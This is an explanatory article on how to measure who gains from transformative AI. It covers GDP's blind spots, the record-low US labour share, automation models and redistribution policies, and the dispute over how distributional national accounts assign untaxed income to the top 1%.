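# How to measure who benefits from transformative AI

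## Why does economic growth not show who gains from AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, in the strongest case by doing nearly all the work for which people now earn wages. Standard growth models predict that output would then grow much faster. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of economic success, would record this growth, but it contains almost no information about whether most people would live better. Economists have therefore looked for distribution-sensitive measures, whose values depend on who receives a gain as well as on its size.

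### GDP, national income and the household in the middle

GDP is the market value of what a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Statisticians also publish real GDP, which removes the effect of price changes. If a country bakes the same number of loaves but sells them at twice the price, its real GDP does not grow. Most claims that living standards have risen rely on real GDP per head, which is real GDP divided by the population.

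National income is GDP minus the value of the machines and buildings that wore out during the year, plus what residents earned abroad, minus what foreigners earned at home. AI could make the difference between GDP and national income large. A data centre adds to GDP in the country where it stands, but its profits go to its owners, who may live abroad. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, a conference volume of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), summarises an analysis by Athey and Morton of countries that import AI. In that analysis, workers there can lose their jobs and also some of their purchasing power, because foreign suppliers with monopoly power take the surplus.

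Income per head, on either definition, is a mean, the total divided by the number of people. If five households have incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $100,000, the mean is $50,000 and the median, the income of the middle household, is $40,000. If the richest household owns shares in an AI company and its income doubles to $200,000, while the other incomes stay the same, the mean rises by 40% to $70,000 and the median stays at $40,000. A headline reporting 40% growth in average income would be correct, even though four of the five households gained nothing.

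The median can also miss changes in poor households' incomes. If the poorest household's income then halved to $10,000, the mean would fall to $68,000 and the median would still not change.

### What makes an AI transformative

The most common definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who proposed it in 2016 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, relays it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, but in much less time. This definition is based on AI's effects, while "artificial general intelligence" describes what a machine can do, regardless of its economic effects.

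Some economists prefer a numerical threshold. One is real output growth of 30% a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that a 2025 version of the same agenda uses a lower threshold, which is growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) at three to five times its historical average. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal also helped to organise a public statement by economists in 2026. According to McKendrick (2026), the statement warns that AI could bring a larger change than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, with large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities.

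None of these thresholds depends on who gains. An economy could grow by 30% a year, and so count as transformed, while the median household gained nothing.

### Three gaps in GDP

All three gaps existed before AI. GDP per head has still been a rough guide to living standards, partly because most families live on wages, and wages have tended to rise with output over long periods. Transformative AI could weaken the link between wages and output, and it could also widen the other two gaps.

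A dollar counts the same in GDP whoever receives it, which is the most important limitation of GDP for measuring who benefits. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large a shift in income this could hide. The paper, published by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models the economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions and does not assign them probabilities. In the most extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, while the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, falls from 60% to 45%.

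Suppose output without AI is 100 and the labour share would have stayed at 60%, so that workers as a group would receive 60. With AI, output is 132 and workers receive 45% of it, which is about 59. The owners of capital therefore receive the whole of the 32% gain, and slightly more. The effects also differ among workers. Pay in cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed. Pay in all other occupations ends up 34% higher. Some of the profit would return to households through pensions and taxes, but the GDP gain would be 32% regardless of how much did.

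Economic models disagree about how much of the gains from AI would go to workers in the long run. Korinek and colleagues point out that in standard models, firms can always build more machines, so capital keeps earning its usual return and the productivity gains end up in wages. In a model by Restrepo, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise, AI can replicate human abilities and labour's share of income approaches zero, even though people keep some economic role. Wages could still exceed today's if the economy grew large enough. Output rises in both accounts, so rising GDP would not be evidence for one over the other.

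GDP also misses the value buyers get from a good beyond the price they pay. Economists call this consumer surplus, and for a free service it is the entire benefit. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025, against an estimated 400 million weekly users. Fewer than one user in twenty-five was paying, and the benefit to the rest did not appear in household consumption. This gap also affects forecasts. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to AI use in the home because it lies largely outside GDP.

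Coyle and Poquiz argue that measured output could fall while people become better off. If a chatbot resolves a medical worry that used to require a paid appointment, a recorded transaction disappears but the patient is no worse off. They expect this mostly in the short run, because the freed resources may eventually raise total output. Similarly, if a service improves while its price stays the same, real output looks flat unless statisticians adjust for quality.

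GDP may also understate what AI does for ordinary people, because it misses the value of free services. Someone whose pay has stagnated may now have a free tutor and a patient adviser on tax forms. Whether such services make up for stagnant pay depends on who uses them and how much they benefit, which GDP doesn't measure either.

Finally, GDP leaves out the things people value but do not buy, such as health, security, and ties to family and friends. It includes spending on hospitals, but not health itself. Coyle and Poquiz note that statisticians often measure the output of health care by its cost or revenue, so a more accurate diagnosis may not show up in GDP.

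A job can provide status and company as well as a wage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that retirees often become happier, while people who lose their jobs against their will become less satisfied with life. Possible explanations include financial security, what society expects of people their age, and whether they chose to stop working. If AI removes a large part of paid work, people's well-being will depend heavily on which of these two groups displaced workers resemble, and an income statistic would capture at most the financial part of the difference.

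### Ranking outcomes for a whole society

Even with the gaps closed, some people will gain and others will lose, so somebody has to decide which overall result is better. A social welfare function is a rule for making that decision. It ranks social outcomes using the wellbeing of every person in the society.

The ranking of two possible futures for the five households can depend on the rule used to compare them. In one future, the richest household gains $100,000 and the others gain nothing. In the other, every household gains $10,000, so the total gain is half as large. If income stands in for wellbeing, a rule that adds up incomes ranks the first future higher. A rule based only on the worst-off household's income ranks the second higher, because that household has $30,000 instead of $20,000. A third rule adds up wellbeing, assuming that a doubling of income is worth the same to anyone.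 It also ranks the second future higher, because the gains there are worth about 1.7 doublings, compared with one in the first.

People who judge a country by its GDP per head are adopting the rule that adds up incomes, usually without saying so. Data can't show that this rule is wrong, because choosing it is an ethical judgment. But whoever publishes a measure can at least state its weights, so that people can argue about them.

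### Kuznets's warning and what became of it

People have objected that national totals reveal little about welfare for as long as the totals have existed. In 1932 the US government was fighting the Great Depression without good figures on the size of the economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) recounts that Senator Robert La Follette wanted more federal spending and needed to know where to direct it. The Senate ordered a study, which the U.S. Department of Commerce published as *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). The economist Simon Kuznets directed the work.

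Kuznets warned in the opening chapter of his report that "economic welfare cannot be adequately measured unless the personal distribution of income is known." He added that no income total accounts for how unpleasant the work of earning it was. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' essay *GDP* collects further passages. Kuznets acknowledged that he left out the unpaid work of family members. He also objected to inferring that a 30% fall in national income means a 30% fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income of another is twice as well off. The report does include a little data on distribution, in a table showing the share of wages, dividends, interest and rents that went to people who reported incomes above $5,000.

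Kuznets regarded national income estimates as indicators of changes in economic welfare, according to the memorial article *Simon Kuznets (1901-1985)*, so he cared about what went into them. His warning did not mean that he opposed the statistic. The warning faded because governments wanted the totals to manage recessions. To work out how much public spending would make up for a fall in output, a finance ministry needs to know the size of the fall but hardly needs to know whose income fell.

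The best-known attempt to revive the warning came in 2009, from a commission set up by the French president Nicolas Sarkozy and led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. It urged governments to shift their attention from production to people's wellbeing. It wanted statisticians to look at household income and consumption, give more prominence to how these are distributed, and measure health, social connections and security directly. *Measuring Welfare Beyond GDP* (Aitken, 2020) reviewed the research on distribution, time use and free digital goods, and concluded that GDP measures marketable output reasonably well but should lose some of its standing. A United Nations expert report took up the same task in 2026.

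Brynjolfsson and colleagues brought AI into this debate with a research agenda that followed a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024 and had funding from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They propose seven groups of indicators, from computing power to interest rates. One group covers the division of income and consists of the labour share and the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). They also ask for new measures of welfare, because free goods often have zero weight in GDP. They call social welfare the ultimate objective, but they discuss what that means for the indicators in one paragraph, and their proposed dashboard is meant mainly to give early notice of explosive growth. The later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), lists income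 distribution and human wellbeing among nine "Grand Challenges".

### Five tests for a measure

A credible measure of who benefits from AI has to pass five tests, and GDP's record on them is mixed.

1. It counts what matters to people. GDP does this in part, since people do want most of what they buy.

2. It shows who gains. GDP fails here completely.

3. It arrives in time to act on. Most countries publish GDP every quarter, which sounds prompt. But Coyle and Poquiz expect official statistics to register a transformation only after long lags, because agencies must first update their classifications, their surveys and sometimes their concepts. They offer a comparison with steam. Tables of what industries bought and sold, had anyone kept them, would have recorded more steam engines and more cotton, and no sign of the factory system.

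4. It allows attribution, which means establishing how much of a change AI caused and how much had some other cause. Efficiency gains from AI typically end up in total factor productivity, and economists calculate that as whatever growth is left over after they have accounted for labour and capital. A leftover does not come with a cause attached. Business surveys help less than one might hope, because they typically record whether a firm uses AI and omit how much it uses or for what.

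5. Outsiders can check it, and interested parties find it hard to game. This is GDP's real strength. Statistical agencies compile it under international rules, and a single company can rarely move it far. A company that reported how many people its AI "benefits" could raise the figure overnight by counting every free account.

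## What does the falling share of income paid to workers show?

Economists calculate the labour share by dividing workers' total pay, including benefits, by an economy's total income. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital as profits, interest and rent, and some goes to governments as taxes on production. Statistical agencies publish both totals every quarter, so the labour share is often the first official statistic to show a shift of income away from workers.

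In the United States, workers' share of income is at a record low on one official measure and below half on the other. The two figures differ by about three percentage points.

### Why there are two official figures

The lower figure divides employee compensation by gross domestic income, the total income earned from production, which in principle equals GDP. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers will probably receive less than half of US income in 2026 as a whole, which would make it the first such year since records began in 1929.

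The higher figure covers only nonfarm businesses. It was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In September, the Bureau put the second-quarter figure at 52.8%.

Part of the gap comes from how the self-employed are treated. Suppose a self-employed plumber earns $80,000 for 2,000 hours of work. The lower figure includes all of this in total income but counts none of it as pay, because the plumber is not an employee. The Bureau instead assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If employees cost $35 an hour, it counts $70,000 as pay for the plumber's work and the other $10,000 as a return on the business. This assumption can credit workers with more than they earned. If the plumber earned only $50,000, the Bureau would still count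 $70,000 as pay.

The Bureau also leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the value that homeowners get from living in their own homes. Wages make up most of the measured output of government and nonprofit institutions, so excluding these sectors lowers the labour share. Owner-occupied housing produces income with almost no wages, so excluding it raises the share.

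Both figures are gross, so total income includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment. This could become a bigger problem with AI, because computer chips lose their value much faster than buildings. Suppose output is 100, pay is 50 and equipment worth 16 wears out each year. The gross labour share is 50%, and the net share, which leaves out the 16, is about 60%. If firms then install servers that raise output to 110, but the extra 10 only covers the cost of replacing the servers, the net share stays the same. The gross share falls to about 45%, even though owners have no more to spend than before.

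Forecasts use their own definitions too. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios start from a labour share of 60%, well above either official figure. Their extreme result of 45% in 2030 is therefore a fall of 15 percentage points, much larger than a comparison with today's 49.6% would suggest.

### The fall since 1980

Compensation fell from 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7%, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*. At the 1980 labour share, compensation would have been about $12,000 a year higher per employed American.

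The share then fell another 1.8 percentage points in one year, about twelve times the average pace since 1980. Profits kept growing, by $384 billion in the second quarter and another $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

The business-sector series has fallen even further, from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Small quarterly movements mean little, though, because revisions can be larger. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a preliminary figure of 54.1% for that quarter, 0.4 points above the revised one. The Bureau's figures for the second and third quarters, 52.8% and 52.7%, differed by only 0.1 points.

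### How much of the fall is due to AI?

AI is plausibly contributing to the fall. A data centre costs billions of dollars and employs few people, and AI can take over office work much as robots took over work in car factories. Firms then pay the owners of machines for work they used to pay staff to do. A 2025 analysis by Minniti and colleagues provides some evidence of this, finding that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* also mentions researchers who think AI is already holding down pay.

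Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the falling labour share largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after the pandemic (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). In his account, AI has so far concentrated the gains further in a few firms. Even so, he thinks the labour share could fall below 50% if this concentration continues. In the 1990s, cheaper software eventually spread productivity gains through the economy and wages followed, but AI may not repeat that pattern.

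Most of the long decline happened before generative AI existed, which supports Daco. Weaker unions and foreign outsourcing are likely causes. Timing is less helpful for recent years. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, finds that the return on capital moved to a higher level after the pandemic, but chatbots also arrived in those years.

Rising prices account for much of the fall in early 2026. The labour share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit, so it falls when firms' prices rise faster than their labour costs. In the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour costs per unit in the business sector rose at an annual rate of 1.2%, while prices rose at 7.4%. That difference alone would lower a share of 53.7% to about 52.9% in one quarter, almost the whole recorded fall. Roytburg attributes the inflation of those months to oil.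 An oil shock can lower the labour share even if AI has no effect, and the fall may reverse when prices settle.

AI cannot be the main cause of the decline in workers' share of income since 1980, and its role in the latest fall is uncertain. Determining that role would require comparing workers or firms that are more and less exposed to AI, which national totals don't allow.

### Did the money go to shareholders?

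The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objects that a falling labour share does not show that shareholders are gaining at workers' expense. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, makes the case for ITIF using growth rates from early 2015 to early 2026:

| Type of income | Growth |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
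| Rental income, including the value of living in one's own home | 92% |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Dividends and interest | 52% |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |

Long argues that households also receive rental income, that governments receive the taxes, and that companies reinvest the profits they keep. Payments to shareholders and lenders grew more slowly than wages.

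Some of the income that did not go to workers went to governments as taxes, and who benefits from it depends on how governments spend it.

The housing argument is weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes owner-occupied housing from its measure of the labour share, which is still at a record low, so the value of living in one's own home cannot explain that fall. That value also goes only to homeowners, who cannot spend it.

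The argument about profits fails, largely because profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders. They can make the shares more valuable, and the company can use them to buy back shares, which gives shareholders cash that does not count as a dividend. Long also cites a chart that shows corporate profits at 12.4% of GDP. If profits had grown only as fast as wages since 2015, they would be about 9.8% of GDP. Owners therefore gained relative to workers by roughly 2.6% of GDP. Reinvestment may raise wages later, but that would be a separate effect, which Long's figures don't show.

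### A smaller share of a larger total

Workers' total pay can rise even as the labour share falls. Suppose output rises from 100 to 150 while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. Workers' total pay rises from 60 to 75, a gain of 25%, while the income of owners and other recipients rises from 40 to 75, a gain of 87.5%. With output at 150, workers' total pay would fall only if the labour share dropped below 40%.

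Defenders of the investment boom make this argument about the past. Axios notes that the median US household's income, after inflation, was 39% higher in 2024 than in 1984 (growth of about 0.8% a year), although the labour share fell.

Real hourly pay has recently grown more slowly than output per hour. In nonfarm businesses, output per hour rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly pay rose 0.7%. Over the year to the second quarter, real hourly pay fell 0.1%.

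### Why the labour share does not identify the winners

The labour share measures only one type of income, and many people receive more than one. A nurse whose pension fund owns stock in AI companies gains from their profits, but that gain does not count as labour income. If enough workers owned enough stock, a falling labour share would do them little harm.

Most people currently own very little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US Gini indices, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

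Labour income also includes very high pay. When an AI company pays a researcher several million dollars in its own stock, the grant counts as compensation and raises the labour share. If the stock later doubles in value, the increase isn't counted as pay or national income, because the national accounts leave out capital gains.

Pay can also diverge between occupations. In the example above, the labour share would still be 50% if the best-paid tenth of workers received all of the extra 15 in total pay and everyone else's wages stayed the same. To find out which households gained, statisticians have to divide wages and profits among them.

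### Why full automation would make ownership decisive

Growiec and colleagues use a simple model to work out where income would go as AI takes over more work. Output depends on physical capital and on thinking, and either people or AI can supply the thinking:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

Here *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital (including chips and robots), *H* is human cognitive work and *AI* is AI software. Physical capital and thinking are complements, so adding more of one helps little without more of the other. In the long run, income flows to whatever is scarce and still necessary. The model has three main scenarios.

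**If AI remains a tool,** people have to direct it, so human thinking stays scarce as AI becomes abundant. AI software's share of income rises at first and then shrinks towards zero, leaving workers and the owners of physical capital to divide the income. Inequality drifts back towards its pre-AI level.

**AI automates some essential tasks.** Workers move to the tasks that only people can do, which pay well because they limit the output of the whole economy. Output rises further than in the first scenario and inequality may stay high for longer, but the final division of income is the same.

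If AI automates every essential task, human thinking is no longer necessary and labour's share of income goes to zero. The share going to AI software may rise sharply for a while, but it also goes to zero, because software can run on whatever hardware exists. Hardware is then the bottleneck, so physical capital's share approaches 100%.

Inequality rises in the third scenario even if nobody's share of the capital changes. In the model, the spread of each resource across people counts towards overall inequality in proportion to the square of that resource's share of income. As an invented example, suppose the spread is 4 for capital and 1 for human skills, and ignore any overlap between the two. If 40% of income goes to capital and 60% to labour, overall inequality is 0.16 × 4 + 0.36 × 1 = 1. If all income goes to capital, it is 4.

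The conclusion about software depends on competition, because Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market power out of the model. If a few AI companies could keep their prices high, they might hold on to a large share of income for a long time.

The paper then compares policies. Under universal basic capital, everyone receives an equal stake in companies but cannot sell it. The other policies raise money and pay it out as a universal basic income, the same cash sum for everyone. The table shows the policies' long-run effects, which are the same in the first two scenarios.

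| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Income inequality, AI as a tool or partial automation | Income inequality, full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Unchanged | Lower | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build chips and robots | Unchanged | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
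| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Tax on AI use | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A tax on AI use, such as a charge per unit of text that a model processes, could reduce inequality considerably at first, because so few people own AI companies. This tax stops working as software's share of income shrinks. A consumption tax discourages investment less than a capital tax does, but it falls on workers as well as owners. Owners cannot avoid a land tax by moving their land abroad, but natural resources currently account for less than 5% of income.

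Capital taxes last longer because they still apply as income shifts to hardware, but owners can move capital abroad or hide its value. The basic income also has to rise with capital income, or it becomes trivial as the economy grows, and owners would have reason to lobby against such increases. Permits would be harder to evade because governments would sell them before anyone built the hardware.

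Universal basic capital grows automatically with the capital stock, and it is the only one of these policies that changes who owns the capital. If two countries automated all their work, the labour share would be close to zero in both, even if one gave every citizen an equal stake in its capital and the other left it with a few families.

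## How can the whole of national income be divided among income groups?

Distributional national accounts divide all of a country's national income, including both wages and profits, among income groups, so the groups' incomes add up to the official total.

*Distributional National Accounts* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2018) divides all US national income among income groups by combining tax, survey and national accounts data going back to 1913. The World Inequality Database uses the same approach across countries, and *Distributional National Accounts Guidelines* (Chancel, Flores and colleagues, 2025) sets out its methods.

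### From tax returns to the national total

Very rich people seldom answer household surveys, and tax returns leave out income that the law exempts or that people hide. Neither source adds up to national income, so researchers combine them in steps:

1. They take total national income from the official accounts.
2. They match it to the income on individual tax returns, which is easy to assign because each return belongs to somebody. In the United States in 2019, this covered about 58% of national income, leaving out capital gains.
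3. They use surveys to add untaxed pay, such as health insurance from an employer.
4. They allocate untaxed income from businesses and investments, including the earnings of pension funds and the profits that companies keep. Usually no record names the recipients, so researchers need a rule, such as dividing kept profits in proportion to the shares people own.
5. They subtract taxes and add benefits to get income after tax. Disposable income stops at cash, but these accounts also have to assign public services such as schools, roads and defence, because the groups must add up to the national total.

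The rules in the fourth and fifth steps can change the result a great deal. The effect of adding one more type of income on the top 1%'s share is

*new share* = (*old share* × *Y* + *q* × *S*) / (*Y* + *S*)

where *Y* is the income already counted, *S* is the added income and *q* is the part of *S* that goes to the top 1%. The share rises only if *q* is larger than the old share.

Two teams of economists have made very different assumptions about who receives one type of business income. One assigns about 65% of it to the top 1%, and the other about 11%. In 2019 the top 1% received 17.2% of the income on tax returns. If this business income were worth 2.2% of national income, adding it would raise their share to about 19.0% under the first assumption and lower it to about 17.0% under the second.

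### Growth for each group

When the groups' incomes add up to national income, researchers can compare each group's growth with the overall average. Piketty, Saez and Zucman found that average income per adult before tax rose by 60% in real terms between 1980 and 2014, but stagnated for the bottom half and rose by 40% for adults between the median and the 90th percentile. Both groups therefore had slower income growth than the overall average suggests.

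The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) now publishes growth by group too. It divides personal income, which includes benefits but leaves out the profits that companies keep. The first two columns of figures below come from BEA's *Distribution of Personal Income*, and the last column and the bottom row are calculated from them. Growth is not adjusted for inflation.

| Households, by income | Share of income, 2024 | Growth, 2025 | Share of the extra income |
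|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 5.3% | 4.1% | 4% |
| Second fifth | 9.5% | 5.8% | 11% |
| Middle fifth | 13.4% | 5.0% | 14% |
| Fourth fifth | 19.0% | 5.4% | 21% |
| Top fifth | 52.8% | 4.6% | 50% |
| All households | 100% | 4.9% | 100% |

Income grew by 4.9% on average in 2025, but more slowly for the poorest households. The top fifth's income also grew more slowly than average, yet this group received half of the extra money because it started with so much more. Someone could correctly argue from this table either that growth favoured the middle or that it mostly went to the top.

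Households at different incomes buy different things, so BEA publishes a separate inflation rate for each tenth of households. If prices rise faster for poor households than for rich ones, a table of income growth that isn't adjusted for inflation makes the poor look better off than they are.

People also move between the groups from year to year. A programmer who loses a well-paid job to AI may drop out of the top fifth, and someone else moves up into it. The table compares the people who were in each fifth in each year, so it cannot show what happened to the programmer.

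### The dispute over the top 1%

Auten and Splinter (2019), in *Top 1 Percent Income Shares*, listed three estimates of the top 1%'s share of US income in 2014: 21.5% from an older series by Piketty and Saez based on tax returns, 16.7% from the Congressional Budget Office, and 13.1% from their own work. They attributed the differences partly to falling marriage rates, employer benefits, tax reforms and income missing from tax returns. Falling marriage rates matter because unmarried couples file two tax returns. If marriage declines mainly among people on lower incomes, the number of returns rises, and the top 1% of returns covers more people.

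The two teams have since revised their methods, but their estimates have not converged. For 2019, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) report in *Income Inequality in the United States* that the top 1% received 19.0% of national income before tax in their series and 13.8% in Auten and Splinter's. After tax, the shares were 15.1% and 8.8%. The trends also differ widely, with the after-tax share rising since 1979 by 6.6 percentage points in the first series and 1.4 in the second. The two after-tax estimates for 1960 were much closer, at 9% and 8%, according to Brookings' primer on the debate, *Measuring income inequality*.

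Piketty and colleagues agree with Auten and Splinter that income on tax returns has become much more concentrated. The top 1%'s share of that income rose from 7.4% in 1979 to 17.2% in 2019. The two teams disagree about how to divide the other 42% of national income, which is untaxed. The published totals imply that Piketty and colleagues assign about 21% of it to the top 1%, while Auten and Splinter assign about 9%.

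Piketty and colleagues trace most of the gap to eight types of income. They are a party to the dispute, but they worked from the spreadsheets and code that Auten and Splinter made public.

| Type of income | Size, % of national income | To the top 1%: Piketty and colleagues | To the top 1%: Auten and Splinter | Effect on the gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untaxed partnership income | 2.2 | 65% | 11% | 1.2 |
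| Untaxed income of S-corporations | 1.7 | 56% | 28% | 0.5 |
| Income hidden from the tax authority | 4.6 | 28% | 11% | 0.8 |
| Earnings of pension funds | 6.7 | 10% | 6% | 0.3 |
| Profits kept by other corporations | 3.1 | 33% | 28% | 0.2 |
| Sales taxes and tariffs | 6.6 | 19% | 7% | 0.8 |
| Public services (after tax only) | 15.7 | 15% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Government deficit (after tax only) | −3.6 | 15% | 18% | 0.1 |

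**Partnerships** account for the largest pretax difference between the estimates of Piketty and colleagues and those of Auten and Splinter. Tax law often lets a business write off equipment much faster than it wears out. A pipeline, for example, lasts 40 years in the national accounts, but its owners can write it off over 15 years or, in some tax years, all at once. The income they shelter this way is counted in national income but doesn't appear on their tax returns. Piketty and colleagues assign it to people who report partnership profits or losses. Auten and Splinter divide it according to the write-offs on individual tax returns, which come mostly from sole proprietors, such as ride-share drivers and owners of small shops. A partnership that bought AI servers could create the same gap, and the two methods would then assign the income to very different people.

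S-corporations are companies whose profits appear on their owners' personal tax returns. Auten and Splinter assign the untaxed part of these profits to owners of ordinary corporations, who are less rich on average because pension funds hold many of the shares.

**Unreported income** has received the most attention. The tax authority estimates it from random audits, and Auten and Splinter start from those audits and add assumptions about what the auditors missed. Piketty and colleagues object that the audits examine sole proprietors thoroughly but leave most partnership and S-corporation income unexamined. But in their accounting, tax evasion explains only 0.2 points of the 3.8-point disagreement about the rise in the pre-tax share. They think earlier comparisons exaggerated its role by combining it with legally exempt income.

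Anyone dividing national income among groups must decide who receives the income that pension funds earn on their assets. Auten and Splinter assign some of it to people with unfunded pensions, which are promises of future payments with no assets behind them. Nearly all of these people are government workers outside the top 1%.

National income includes sales taxes, although no worker or owner earns them. Auten and Splinter add these taxes to the pre-tax income of the people who pay them. Under their method, someone who lives entirely on benefits and pays sales tax has a positive income before tax and benefits, and a new tariff makes pre-tax incomes look more equal. Piketty and colleagues instead scale up everyone's income by the same percentage to account for these taxes.

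**Government spending** on public services has the largest effect after tax. Auten and Splinter assign half of it equally, about $4,500 a person in 2019, and the other half in proportion to income. Piketty and colleagues assign all of it in proportion to income, so it does not affect inequality. Under Auten and Splinter's rule, taxing the rich more to buy military AI would raise the measured incomes of poor households, even though they would have no more to spend.

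### How far the evidence settles it

The evidence on partnerships favours Piketty and colleagues. They show that partnerships generate all of the excess write-offs in this category, while sole proprietors write off slightly less than their equipment and buildings lose in value. They also tested other ways to divide the income among partners, including one that assigns 30% to pension funds and other broad financial wealth. Between 55% and 72% of the income still went to the top 1%, far above 11%. If Auten and Splinter changed only their treatment of partnerships and S-corporations, their estimate of the top 1%'s pre-tax income share in 2019 would rise from 13.8% to about 15.5%.

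Public services have to be divided among income groups by convention, because nobody knows how much an aircraft carrier, for example, is worth to a particular household. Dividing its cost in proportion to income is as much a convention as dividing it equally. An after-tax share that counts only cash and near-cash benefits avoids this choice, but the incomes it is based on no longer add up to national income.

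In December 2023, Auten and Splinter replied to an earlier round of criticism. In the text reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), they call their method "fundamentally a data-driven approach" and say that other assumptions would change the top 1%'s share little. They also consider their estimates broadly consistent with rising wealth at the top. The reply does not address Piketty and colleagues' detailed analysis of partnerships, which was published later, in August 2026. Piketty and colleagues accept one of Auten and Splinter's corrections, the removal of taxpayers who live abroad, and consider the division of kept profits a legitimate subject of disagreement.

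*Measuring Income Inequality* (Clarke and Kopczuk, 2025) describes the underlying trade-off. Income in tax records can be assigned to identifiable people but is a shrinking part of total income, and broader totals are harder to assign. This makes AI's effect harder to detect, because the two teams' estimates of the top 1%'s pre-tax share for the same year differ by 5.2 points, and even a large effect of AI on that share might be smaller. Comparing years within one series helps, but only if untaxed income does not shift towards the types that the series assigns badly.

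### Faster and official series

Full accounts take years because researchers have to wait for detailed tax data. Blanchet, Saez and Zucman (2023) devised a quicker method and publish the results on a website called Realtime Inequality. They start from the latest annual distribution and project it forward month by month with public data that arrive sooner. They tested the method on past years back to 1976. According to Blanchet and Saez, new estimates appear within hours of each quarterly release of the national accounts. They used the series to follow incomes through the pandemic and found that real disposable income for the bottom half was 20% higher in 2021 than in 2019, then fell in early 2022 as the government withdrew its emergency support. A sudden loss of office jobs to AI could show up about as quickly, though the estimates for top incomes would still depend on old patterns of ownership.

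BEA's official series is slower. In June 2026, BEA (2026) released updated figures up to 2023, provisional ones for 2024 and an experimental estimate for 2025. For the 2025 estimate, BEA uses machine learning to model how the annual distributions relate to national totals, then applies that relationship to the latest totals. This estimate divides households only into fifths. Even for 2024, BEA gives only ranges for the top 1% and top 5%, because it does not yet have the necessary tax data. The official figures are therefore least precise for the top income groups, where large gains from AI would probably appear first.

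The data for 2024 show how income from ownership can offset wage gains. *U.S. income data for 2024*, from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, reports that the top tenth's share of personal income matched its 2022 level, the highest since the series began in 2000. Wages for the bottom 90% of households had grown faster since 2019 than in the two decades before. But the top tenth's income from interest and dividends grew by nearly 4% a year, and its business income by 2.7% a year, so inequality did not fall.

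The Federal Reserve measures wealth, meaning what households own minus what they owe. Its distributional accounts combine quarterly national totals with a detailed household survey held every three years. *The Distributional Financial Accounts* describes how the staff first use the survey to build a measure that matches each type of asset and debt in the national totals. They then estimate each group's holdings between surveys, forecast them after the latest one, and use the results to divide the totals among the groups.

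These figures are available less than three months after the quarter ends. Data for the second quarter of 2026 were out by 18 September and show that the top 1% held 36.5% of financial assets, up from 35.1% a year earlier (St. Louis Fed, *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports that when homes and debts are also counted, the top 1% held 32.5% of household wealth, the most since records began in 1989, and the bottom half held 2.3%.

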